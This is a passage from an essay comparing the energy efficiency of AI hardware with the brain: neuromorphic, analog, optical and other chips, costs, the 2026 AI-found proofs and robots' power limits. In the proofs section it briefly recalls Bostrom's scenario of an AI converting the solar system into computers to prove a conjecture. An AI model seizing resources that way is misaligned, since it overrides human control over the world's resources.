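*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. Each of the model's 14 main layers ran on its own card, and the output layer used the other two. Only small intermediate results had to travel between cards. The researchers also ran the model on several Nvidia GPUs, including the H100 and the L4, a smaller accelerator that draws 72 watts.

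| Hardware | Requests at once | Joules per token | Milliseconds per token for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 0.024 | 1 |
| H100 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| H100 | 16 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| L4 | 64 | 0.052 | 46 |

IBM's headline result is that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the H100, but NorthPole was serving 28 requests and the H100 only one. With 16 requests on the H100, the advantage falls to about nine times. Against a busy L4, it is only 2.2 times, although NorthPole answers each user far faster.

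Other details of the test affect the comparison. Appuswamy and colleagues used one power figure for each GPU whatever its workload, which probably overstates the energy the GPUs used when handling few requests. The GPUs also used 16-bit numbers for the signals between neurons, because the researchers knew of no GPU software that could do this in 4 bits. On the other hand, IBM made NorthPole with an older 12-nanometre process than those used for the H100 and L4, and a NorthPole made with their technology would probably do better.

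NorthPole still needs several users at once to keep its cards busy, because each token has to pass through them in order. With only one user, most of the cards are idle at any moment.

NorthPole's small memory is a bigger problem. The chip holds 224 megabytes, about a thousandth of the HBM attached to one Rubin chip. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a 30-kilowatt rack of 288 cards. One copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes 84 cards, so the rack can run three copies. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b would need 440 cards in two racks.

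With 28 users and 2.8 milliseconds per token, each copy of the 8-billion-weight model produces 10,000 tokens per second. Three copies produce 30,000, so the rack uses about one joule per token. The cards, at up to 55 watts each, use up to 0.46 joules of that. A busy B200 used 0.15 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B, which is four times as large. But NorthPole's users get their answers much faster, at about 360 tokens per second each.

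Storing a brain's synapses would take about 260,000 NorthPole chips, using the low estimate of 59 terabytes. The chips would fill more than 900 racks and draw 27 megawatts. Three Vera Rubin racks could hold the same amount in HBM. So although NorthPole saves energy on moving data, it is much further than a GPU from matching the brain in size.

### Signals only when something changes

Spiking chips copy another feature of the brain. Their artificial neurons send a signal only when their input crosses a threshold, and a synapse does no work until a signal arrives. This could save a lot of energy, because signalling uses a lot of it even in a brain. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) cites an estimate that the cortex's grey matter uses about 1.67 watts for communication and only 0.05 watts for computation.

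Intel's largest such system is Hala Point, which it delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States (Intel 2024). It has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. It can simulate 1.15 billion neurons, about as many as an owl's brain has, and 128 billion synapses. That is about 110 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron has a thousand or more. Holding 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which would draw 2 megawatts at full power.

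Intel also reports that Hala Point can do 15 trillion operations per joule, which would put it well inside the brain's estimated range. This figure comes from a very favourable test, in which engineers fed random noise to a network with nine-tenths of its connections removed and only a tenth of its neurons active at any time. The system's stated top speed of 20 quadrillion operations per second is about 50 times the 380 trillion synapses it can process per second, so the stated speed seems to include operations that the chips skipped.

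Counting only synapses that the hardware processes gives a fairer comparison with the brain.

| System | Synaptic events per joule |
|---|---|
| Human brain | 3.5 to 35 trillion |
| IBM TrueNorth (2014) | 0.4 trillion |
| Intel Hala Point (2024) | 0.15 trillion |
| SpiNNaker2 (2026) | about 0.007 trillion or less |

The TrueNorth figure comes from Katti and colleagues. The one for Hala Point divides its top rate by its maximum power.

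SpiNNaker2 comes last because its designers chose flexibility over efficiency. The chip has 152 small general-purpose processors and simulates neurons in software, so researchers can try almost any kind of network on it. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons and 1.8 billion synaptic events per second. The figure in the table assumes that the chip draws only 0.25 watts, roughly what it uses when idle.

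SpiNNaker2 does up to 2.7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on ordinary neural networks, close to the H100's 2.9 trillion. Katti and colleagues list a much higher 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker2, citing a 2019 paper, and 5.65 trillion for the H100, nearly twice its figure for ordinary arithmetic. Tables of such numbers are useful only if every entry counts operations the same way.

A chip's energy advantage can also disappear once the rest of the system is included. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules per simulation, orders of magnitude less than an ordinary processor or a GPU. But loading data and communicating with the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as the same steps on the other machines.

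Language models have been a hard test for spiking hardware. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million weights, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. With these weights, the Loihi 2 chip can add instead of multiply, and it can skip the roughly 35% of weights that are zero. They ran one block of the model on the chip and estimated that the whole model would use 0.405 joules per token.

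Two models of similar size used at least 0.72 and 0.79 joules per token on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. Loihi 2 would save nearly half that energy. But the adapted model averaged about 40% on a set of language tests, while one of the two on the Jetson scored 51%. The adapted model used about 10 joules per token on an H100, though only because the GPU was serving a single request. A busy B200 uses less than half as much energy per token as Loihi 2 while running a model more than 80 times as large.

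Spiking software doesn't save energy on ordinary hardware. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking language model with a similarly sized version of GPT-2 on the same GPU. The spiking model used roughly 2.8 joules per token, and GPT-2 used 0.9. GPUs are built for dense arithmetic, and the spiking model ran at a quarter of GPT-2's speed.

Spiking chips work best when little happens most of the time. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when the light reaching it changes. Operators already use such cameras to track space debris, and the Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for low-power sensors, according to Riaz in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*. Heart monitoring is another natural use, and like the others it doesn't need billions of weights. According to Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity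 for split-second motor control* (2026), a device modelled on the cerebellum detected irregular heartbeats in simulated tests with 98% accuracy, within a fifth of a heartbeat.

Kwabena Boahen, a bioengineer at Stanford, wants each signal in a chip to carry more information so that fewer signals are needed. Stanford HAI's *Brains Could Help Solve a Fundamental Problem in Computer Engineering* (2022) describes his model of a dendrite that responds only when certain neurons fire in a certain order. Suppose ten neurons stand for the digits 0 to 9 and a dendrite recognises one sequence of four. Its single response then identifies one of 10,000 numbers, which would take 14 binary digits. Sending fewer signals would also produce less heat, the main obstacle to stacking chips. Boahen thinks this could eventually let a phone run GPT-3, but he accepts that it may take decades.

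### Letting physics do the arithmetic

Analog chips come closest to Mead's factor of 10,000. They represent numbers as voltages and currents that can vary smoothly, and can multiply numbers inside the memory that stores them.

In a typical design, horizontal and vertical wires form a grid with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is its voltage multiplied by its conductance. The currents in a column flow into one wire, where they add up.

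Take a column with three cells:

| Voltage (input) | Conductance (weight) | Current |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 volts | 2 microsiemens | 0.2 microamps |
| 0.2 volts | 5 microsiemens | 1.0 microamps |
| 0.3 volts | 1 microsiemens | 0.3 microamps |
| | Total | 1.5 microamps |

In units of 0.1 volts and 1 microsiemens, the grid has calculated 1 × 2 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 15. The three cells use a total of 0.31 microwatts (the sum of each cell's voltage times its current). If the voltages last 10 nanoseconds, the cells use 3.1 femtojoules, or about one femtojoule for each multiplication and addition. Rubin, at its peak 4-bit speed, uses about 120 femtojoules for the same work.

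But the result is still a current, so if the next step is digital, a converter has to measure it and write it as bits. Suppose the converter uses 2 picojoules (2,000 femtojoules) for an 8-bit result. Spread over three cells, that adds 667 femtojoules to each multiplication, and the saving disappears. With 256 cells in the column, it adds only 8 femtojoules, for a total of about 9 per multiplication, roughly a thirteenth of Rubin's figure.

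Making the columns even taller may not help. A column of 1,024 cells can produce a total four times as large, so the converter needs two more bits to measure it just as finely. If each extra bit doubles the converter's energy use, it uses 8 picojoules to measure the total, and the energy per multiplication stays the same. Converting the digital inputs into voltages also takes energy.

Real chips have further overheads. IBM's research chip HERMES has 64 analog cores that store weights in a material whose conductance changes with its crystal structure. Katti and colleagues give its efficiency as 9.8 trillion operations per joule at low precision and 2.5 trillion at high precision. A multiplication and an addition together therefore take 200 to 800 femtojoules, more than on Rubin at its 4-bit peak. However, HERMES is at a disadvantage because it is made with an older manufacturing process.

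Engineers disagree about what limits analog chips. Olin-Ammentorp thinks they can succeed only if they avoid most conversions between analog and digital, because digital arithmetic on short numbers has become so efficient. A chip could do this by keeping signals analog from one layer to the next, or by representing a number by the timing of a pulse instead of its size. Katti and colleagues consider conversion a secondary problem for HERMES. They are more concerned about variation between memory cells and how few weights fit in a given area. Both problems could be serious at once, since a chip with unreliable cells needs more correction and a chip with few cells has to exchange more data with other chips.

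Better memory cells could improve reliability. Many research devices are memristors, whose resistance depends on the current or voltage previously applied to them. In most metal-oxide memristors, tiny conducting threads form and break somewhat randomly. A Cambridge team led by Babak Bakhit avoided the threads by changing the height of an energy barrier inside a layer of modified hafnium oxide. According to New Atlas' *Brain-inspired chip could reduce AI energy use by 70%*, the device has hundreds of stable conductance levels, and switching it takes between a femtojoule and a picojoule.

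That figure is the energy needed to change a stored weight in a single device. It leaves out the wires, converters and control circuits of a complete chip, and running a trained model mostly involves reading weights. The team's claim that the technology could cut computing energy by more than 70% is therefore a projection. Even if it is right, a 70% cut means about 3.3 times as much work per joule, which ordinary accelerators would achieve in about five years at their usual rate of improvement. The manufacturing process also needs about 700°C, far more than standard chip production can tolerate.

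Arrays of other new memory cells are also far too small to hold a useful model. Katti and colleagues favour a cell made from aluminium scandium nitride, which can store three to five bits and keep them for more than ten years without power. Manufacturers could add it on top of finished silicon circuits. Katti and colleagues show an array that holds 2 kilobytes, and they think a commercial process could produce one of 100 megabytes in a similar area.

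### Chips that run only one model

A digital chip can avoid fetching weights altogether if its designers build them into the circuit. This also simplifies the arithmetic. To multiply a number by five, for example, the circuit can use one adder instead of a full multiplier, adding the number to four times itself. Multiplying by four shifts the binary digits two places, which only requires arranging the wires differently.

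All the weights would be available at once, so the chip would not have to serve many users to be efficient. But logic circuits take up more room than memory. If each weight needed ten transistors, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors could hold 8 billion weights. A network with 10¹⁴ weights would take 12,500 of these chips, whereas the HBM attached to about 200 Rubin chips could hold it.

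Such a chip also becomes obsolete when people stop using its model, and designing and making a replacement takes months. The owner could adjust the model slightly by adding a small set of changeable weights, a method developers already use to adapt large models with less computation. If learning something required changes throughout the network, the owner would still need a new chip.

### Hinton's trade-off

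Analog weights can change, but they are hard to copy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that we have to accept this to get the energy savings of analog hardware. No two analog devices are identical. A cell that should have a conductance of 5 microsiemens might have 5.2 on one chip and 4.7 on another. A network trained on the first chip adjusts its other weights to suit the 5.2, so the whole set may work badly on the second. Hinton calls this kind of computing "mortal computation" because the network's knowledge is lost when its hardware fails.

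Digital chips use more energy partly because they force every signal to be a clear zero or one. This lets any number of machines run exactly the same weights. The machines can also learn from different data and combine the changes, so each copy benefits from the data the others were trained on. A mortal computer, whose weights are tied to its own hardware, can pass on its knowledge only by having another machine learn from its answers, which is slower and loses detail.

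Training each analog device separately could cancel the energy saving. Training a model of 10 billion weights takes about 22 megawatt-hours by the estimate given earlier. If each device needed that much energy for training, one that saved 100 watts would have to run for 25 years to make up for it.

In practice the trade-off is less strict. Katti and colleagues note that most neuromorphic chips run weights that developers trained on GPUs or other ordinary hardware. Engineers can make the copied weights work by periodically recalibrating the cells and adding random errors during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. These steps use some energy and reduce precision somewhat, so making the weights easier to copy removes part of the chip's advantage. Hinton's argument applies most strongly to analog machines that learn throughout their lives, as brains do.

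### Light, reversible circuits and random noise

An optical chip represents numbers by the brightness of light. It multiplies by letting through a set fraction of a beam and adds by letting several beams fall on one detector. The multiplication can take very little energy, but the chip has the same conversion problem as an analog memory grid. At the 5 picojoules per bit quoted earlier for an optical link, converting a 4-bit number to light and back takes 20 picojoules. Rubin can do about 170 multiplications and additions with that energy, so an optical chip has to use each number at least that many times before it saves energy.

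Optical chips are also unlikely to match the brain on size. The light they use has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, which keeps their parts much larger than transistors. The chips also still need electronic memory for the weights, unless the optical parts store them.

Reversible computing tries to avoid the Landauer limit. An ordinary AND gate outputs a one only if both inputs are ones. A zero could come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate loses the information about which one it received. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues explain in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (2016) that such operations have no minimum energy in theory and can still carry out any computation.

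A reversible computer has to do extra work, either storing its intermediate results or running the calculation backwards to clear them without erasing anything. It also has to move charge slowly, because fast changes waste energy as heat. Today's transistors still use so much more energy than the Landauer limit that reversible circuits would have to remove much larger losses before the limit mattered.

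DeBenedictis and colleagues also show that a learning machine could go below the usual limit without being fully reversible. They consider an artificial synapse that stores either −1 or +1. At each step it has a 1% chance of receiving something to learn, and only 1% of that is new, so it overwrites old information about once in 10,000 steps. It must release at least about 0.0006 kT of heat per step, roughly a thousandth of the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. The physical minimum for brain-like learning could therefore be very low, though the calculation assumes an idealised device.

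Thermodynamic computing uses the random thermal motion that ordinary chips have to suppress. A switch with an energy barrier of only a few kT flips back and forth at random, and a small voltage can make it spend more time in one state than the other. A network of such switches can produce random samples from a complicated set of possibilities, which suits AI methods that rely on random sampling.

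The saving depends on how many samples a task needs. The error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples. Developers would also have to redesign their models around sampling, and the chip would still need ordinary circuits to set the voltages and read the results.

### Living neurons

The most direct way to get the efficiency of neurons is to use living neurons. Researchers can grow them on a plate of electrodes that stimulate the cells and record their impulses. At the brain's average of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per neuron, a million neurons would need about 0.2 milliwatts.

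The equipment around the neurons needs far more power than they do, because it has to keep them warm, supply nutrients, remove waste and run the electrodes. If it drew 100 watts, the complete system would use 500,000 times as much power as the neurons. A larger culture would spread that power over more cells, but it would need something like blood vessels to keep the cells in the middle alive.

Living neurons also have an extreme form of the copying problem. Nobody can set each synapse to a chosen strength, so there is no way to load a trained model into a culture of neurons. Each culture would have to learn for itself, and what it learned would be lost when its cells died.

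### Cheaper arithmetic or cheaper memory?

Many of these designs are meant to make multiplication more efficient. Olin-Ammentorp thinks inventors should concentrate on cheap, dense memory close to the arithmetic units, because chip companies are already working hard on the efficiency of arithmetic.

The figures for Rubin support him when a machine serves one user. Fetching a 4-bit weight from HBM takes about 12 picojoules, while multiplying by it and adding the result takes about 0.12.

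| Change | One use per fetch | 100 uses per fetch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.12 | 0.24 |
| Arithmetic takes no energy | 12.00 | 0.12 |
| Fetching takes a hundredth of the energy | 0.24 | 0.12 |

*Picojoules per multiplication and addition.*

When a machine serves one user, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save only 1% of the total, while fetching weights from memory more efficiently would cut the total 50-fold. If the machine uses each weight 100 times per fetch, either change would save about half. Better memory would therefore help a robot or a private assistant much more than a large data centre.

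Olin-Ammentorp suggests using flash, the memory in phones and storage cards. Manufacturers keep making it denser by adding layers, while SRAM and DRAM have nearly stopped improving. Flash wears out after a limited number of changes, but that hardly matters for general knowledge that rarely changes, and other memory could hold what the machine has learned recently. Moving all of the flash memory's contents to a separate processor would take too long, as the 17-minute reading time given earlier shows, so some of the arithmetic would have to happen inside the memory. Experimental accelerators already do this, but large models would need it on a much bigger scale.

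None of these designs has displaced the GPU, partly because of software. According to Katti and colleagues, spiking networks are still hard to train, and the programming tools for them are immature. GPUs can handle both training and inference, and they can run new kinds of models without a new chip. They also sell in such large numbers that Nvidia can afford the newest manufacturing processes, while NorthPole uses a 12-nanometre process and SpiNNaker2 a 22-nanometre one. Mamaluy and colleagues say that current neuromorphic chips do too few operations per second to train large models. Most of these chips are also digital CMOS, so they face the same physical limits as GPUs.

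This success is partly historical. Olin-Ammentorp points out that neural networks developed around the GPUs that were already available, so researchers favoured methods that GPUs run well. But Scholze and colleagues argue that some newer language models, which use only a few of their many small sub-networks for each token, suit GPUs poorly and are closer to what neuromorphic chips do. If developers move further in that direction, other hardware will have a better chance of closing the gap.

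Alternative hardware will also have to improve faster than ordinary chips. Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic and other partly analog designs to become 10 to 100 times as energy-efficient as the digital technology of 2020 within 10 to 20 years. If GPUs kept doubling their efficiency every 2.7 years, they would improve 13-fold in 10 years and 170-fold in 20. The alternatives would gain a clear lead only if GPU progress slowed. That is likely, because shrinking transistors is expected to bring only small gains.

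## Does AI need to be as small and frugal as a brain?

If nothing replaces the GPU soon, AI will run for years on machines that are far larger than a brain and use far more power. For a machine in a building, this matters mostly for cost, and electricity is a small part of that. Size and power use are a more serious handicap for a robot, drone or phone, which has to carry its own computer and battery.

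### A building instead of a skull

A brain has to fit inside a head that can pass through the birth canal, while a data centre can be as large as its owner can afford. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

Growth on this scale has made some arguments about hardware out of date. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell disputed the idea that an AI could improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within days. He calculated that all the world's high-end GPUs could do about 10²⁶ operations a day, and he thought that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. Colossus 2 alone can now do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a day at its 16-bit peak.

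The same essay explains why efficiency might matter anyway. Cannell's formula for how much intelligence a machine can have is roughly:

intelligence = intelligence per operation × operations per joule × joules

A second version uses dollars instead of joules, and the version that gives the lower result sets the limit. With a fixed supply of energy, a machine that does 100 times as many operations per joule can be 100 times as capable by this measure. But an owner can also make up for a machine that is 100 times less efficient by supplying 100 times the energy, if the price makes that practical.

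### Electricity and wages

Running one kilowatt for a year (8,760 hours) at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $880. The next table applies this price to the brain and to the machines described earlier. As before, six Vera Rubin racks hold one brain-sized set of weights.

| | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 watts | $18 |
| One of 500 copies sharing six racks | 2.7 kilowatts | $2,400 |
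| One rack | 227 kilowatts | $199,000 |
| One mind alone on six racks | 1,400 kilowatts | $1.2 million |

Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour, or $100,000 to $200,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. The extra electricity for one of the 500 copies costs a trivial amount by comparison, even though the copy uses 135 times as much power as a brain. Electricity for a mind with six racks to itself would cost more than several engineers earn. The energy gap is therefore much more affordable when many copies share the same weights.

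Chips cost more than the power to run them. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number). At that price, a Vera Rubin rack's 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers would cost about $3.3 million. Spread over four years, that is $830,000 a year, four times the cost of the electricity.

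Six racks would then cost about $6.2 million a year in chips and electricity, or $12,400 for each of 500 copies. This estimate leaves out the building, the network and the staff, and it assumes that the chips run at their peak speed. But the cost per copy could be several times higher and still be less than an engineer's pay.

Electricity is an even smaller part of what customers pay. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that 300 billion tokens from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would cost $15 million at public prices, or $50 per million tokens. At the 3.7 joules per token that Oviedo and colleagues estimated for large models, a million tokens use about one kilowatt-hour, which costs 10 cents. Even if Astra uses ten times as much energy, electricity would be 2% of the price. A chip as efficient as a brain would barely change the bill unless it was also cheaper to make.

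AI can still cost as much as people do. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging, which costs $50 to $100 in wages, cost only $1 to $10 with GPT-5, but people with cheap agents tend to run many of them. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, agents across its research staff were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000, or more than $150,000 and $1.75 million over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

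AI seems to have improved for reasons other than companies spending more on each task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, left out models that cost too much compared with a human doing the same work. The measure of ability still doubled about every three months, even under the strictest cost limit. This result may be too favourable, because models may succeed more often on tasks that happen to be cheap.

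### Aircraft and birds

People who think brain-like efficiency is unnecessary often point to aircraft, which carry more than birds and fly faster but use far more energy. In rough figures, a pigeon in flight uses about 30 watts, travels at 60 kilometres an hour and can carry perhaps 35 grams, a tenth of its weight. A large airliner burns fuel at a rate of about 120 megawatts, travels at 900 kilometres an hour and carries about 40 tonnes.

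The airliner uses four million times as much power as the pigeon, but it uses only about 12 kilojoules to move a kilogram of cargo one kilometre, while the pigeon uses about 51. Whether the airliner looks wasteful or frugal depends on the unit of work. The same is true of a language model that uses less energy per word than a brain but more per operation.

Engineers gave up smallness to get this result. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes engineering as a series of such trade-offs: a larger wing gives more lift but also more drag. An airliner cannot land on a branch or live on seeds, so the analogy supports large AI systems only for jobs that a large, stationary machine can do.

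### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is one of those jobs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The work took six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

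In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same problem to illustrate how an AI might seek unlimited hardware. He imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to prove the hypothesis, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls, but existing data centres turned out to be enough for the proof.

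In another proof, from September 2026, OpenAI's AI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this question for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes roughly 10,000 agents working at once. They wrote about 130 billion tokens and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them worked the whole time, they spent about 880,000 agent-hours, and each wrote about 40 tokens per second.

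OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At GPT-6 Astra's public price, the tokens would cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour. The model was more capable than Astra and had not been released, so its real cost could be quite different.

At 3.7 joules per token, the agents' writing would take about 130 megawatt-hours. Over 88 hours, that averages 1.5 megawatts, as much power as 76,000 brains use, or nearly eight brains per agent. The real figure was probably higher, because the model may be larger than those Oviedo and colleagues studied and because agents also use energy to reread earlier work. Yet 130 megawatt-hours would cost only about $13,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

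These results show that an AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work without being as small as a brain, but efficiency still matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* interprets the run as a shift from how clever a single model is to how much of it an organisation can afford to use on one question. Only organisations that can spend millions of dollars could repeat such a run, so cheaper computing would widen access even if it added nothing to what the best-funded laboratories can do.

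The proofs also don't show how well AI does other work. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the skill behind the proofs doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its own office. The six included two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

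Whether better hardware would fix this depends on why models fall short. If they fall short because they cannot learn a job the way a new employee does, the memory gap could matter, since a copy that keeps changing its weights cannot share them with 499 others. If they fall short because developers haven't trained them on the right tasks, more efficient chips would help only by making that training cheaper.

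### How software makes up for hardware

The first factor in Cannell's formula, intelligence per operation, depends on software. Developers can train a small model for longer, or train it on a larger model's answers, until it does what only a larger model could do before. Each token then takes fewer operations and weights. Developers can also design a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, or improve the programs that reduce the chip's idle time.

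The combined effect has been a steep fall in price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for $0.0004 per question.

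Better hardware explains only a small part of this 13-fold fall in price. Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. A 13-fold fall is 3.7 halvings, and a 49% improvement in chips accounts for about 0.6 of a halving, or 16% of the total.

Competition also affects prices, so software doesn't explain all of the rest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in prices, of five to ten times a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, it looks at open models, where competition keeps prices closer to costs, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. That leaves about a threefold improvement a year. The next table combines this with Epoch AI's figure for chips, using the faster estimate of a tenfold fall in prices.

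| Cause | Improvement per year | Share of the fall, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3 times | 48% |
| Better chips for the money | 1.5 times | 17% |
| Competition and everything else | 2.2 times | 35% |

If the total fall is only fivefold, algorithms account for about two-thirds of it and chips for a quarter. These shares are rough because the two sources measured different things over different periods, but algorithms contributed more than chips under either estimate.

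Lower prices may also exaggerate the technical gain. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. One reader of their article pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors' money may account for part of the fall. Another expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall more slowly than the cost of a test score, because finished work also involves failed attempts and human review.

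Developers also use much of the saving to build more capable models. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the leading models on its tests has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of any fixed level of performance fell. Software progress therefore reduces the hardware needed for what AI can already do, but not the total amount of hardware in use.

In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on one consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several tests. This makes Byrnes's gaming-PC estimate somewhat more plausible, although the tests measure much less than the scientific ability he had in mind.

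Some tasks can be done with very little hardware. Cannell's example is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself Go. The rules of Go are so simple that a small, fast network can master the game, and most of a brain's capacity would be wasted on it. Training AlphaZero, however, took 5,000 of Google's AI chips and far more games than any person could play in a lifetime.

### Machines that carry their own computer

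A robot cannot make up for inefficiency by adding racks of computers, because it is limited to what it can carry. For example, 1X says the battery in NEO, its humanoid home robot, holds 842 watt-hours and lasts about four hours, so the whole robot uses an average of about 210 watts. Its computer is a Jetson Thor, which Nvidia rates at 40 to 130 watts.

| | Jetson Thor | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 40 to 130 watts | 20 watts |
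| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ (4-bit peak) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Memory | 128 gigabytes | 100 gigabytes to 590 terabytes |
| Weights read per second (4-bit) | 5 × 10¹¹ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |

Nvidia advertises twice this speed by counting multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Even without them, the robot's computer matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain in raw speed, and it could hold Byrnes's 100 gigabytes of learned information. But its memory bandwidth is only 273 gigabytes per second, so it can read 100 gigabytes fewer than three times a second. A language model that used 200 billion 4-bit weights (100 gigabytes) for each token would produce about two words a second, slightly slower than speech.

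Robot makers therefore use much smaller models for movement. 1X says Redwood, a model it developed to control NEO, has about 160 million weights. At four bits each, the weights take up 80 megabytes, which a Jetson Thor could read more than 3,000 times a second.

The value of a more efficient computer depends on how much power the present one uses. If it uses 40 of the robot's 210 watts, replacing it with a 20-watt computer would extend the battery life from 4 hours to 4.4. If it uses 130 watts, the same change would extend it to 8.4 hours. Either improvement would be convenient but hardly essential for a home robot that can recharge between jobs.

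Flying machines have less energy to spare. DJI's Mavic 3, a camera drone that weighs about 900 grams, can hover for 40 minutes on a 77 watt-hour battery, so it uses about 115 watts. Adding a computer that draws 130 watts would cut the hover time to 19 minutes, even if the computer weighed nothing. A 20-watt computer would cut it to 34 minutes. The computer's weight would shorten both times further, because a heavier drone needs more power to hover.

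Even the brain's 20 watts would be too much for a phone or an implant. A typical phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, so a 20-watt processor would drain it in 45 minutes and make the phone too hot to hold. A brain implant can use only tens of milliwatts, about a thousandth of the brain's own power, before it overheats the surrounding tissue. These devices can run useful AI only if the models are much smaller than a brain, or if most of the computing happens elsewhere.

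### Can the computing happen elsewhere?

A robot that sends its camera images to a data centre and receives instructions back needs only a radio and a modest computer. It also gains from batching, since the data centre can serve many robots with the same weights. The main drawbacks are delay and dependence on the connection.

Running a model in a distant data centre adds little delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. A mobile network commonly adds 20 to 50 milliseconds. A large model may then take a few hundred milliseconds to process an image and begin its answer. For comparison, a person takes about 200 to 250 milliseconds to react to something they see.

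How much delay a robot can tolerate depends on what it is doing, and balance is among the most demanding tasks. A standing robot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. Without correction, a small tilt grows by a factor of

e^(t/τ), where τ = √(height of the centre of mass ÷ gravity)

With the centre of mass one metre above the ground, τ is about 0.32 seconds.

| Time without correction | Example | Growth of the tilt |
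|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | one step of a fast control program | 2% |
| 50 milliseconds | a mobile network's round trip | 17% |
| 250 milliseconds | a person's reaction to something seen | 120% |
| 1 second | a brief loss of signal | 23-fold |

A robot might stay upright with a steady delay of 50 milliseconds, but it would probably fall if the signal dropped for a second. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the reflexes on the robot and sending only slower decisions to the data centre. Helix, a control system from the robotics company Figure, already separates fast reflexes from slower decisions. A network of 80 million weights adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second, while one of 7 billion weights interprets the scene and spoken instructions seven to nine times a second. Figure runs both on the robot, but the larger one updates slowly enough that a data centre with a fast connection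 could take over some of its work.

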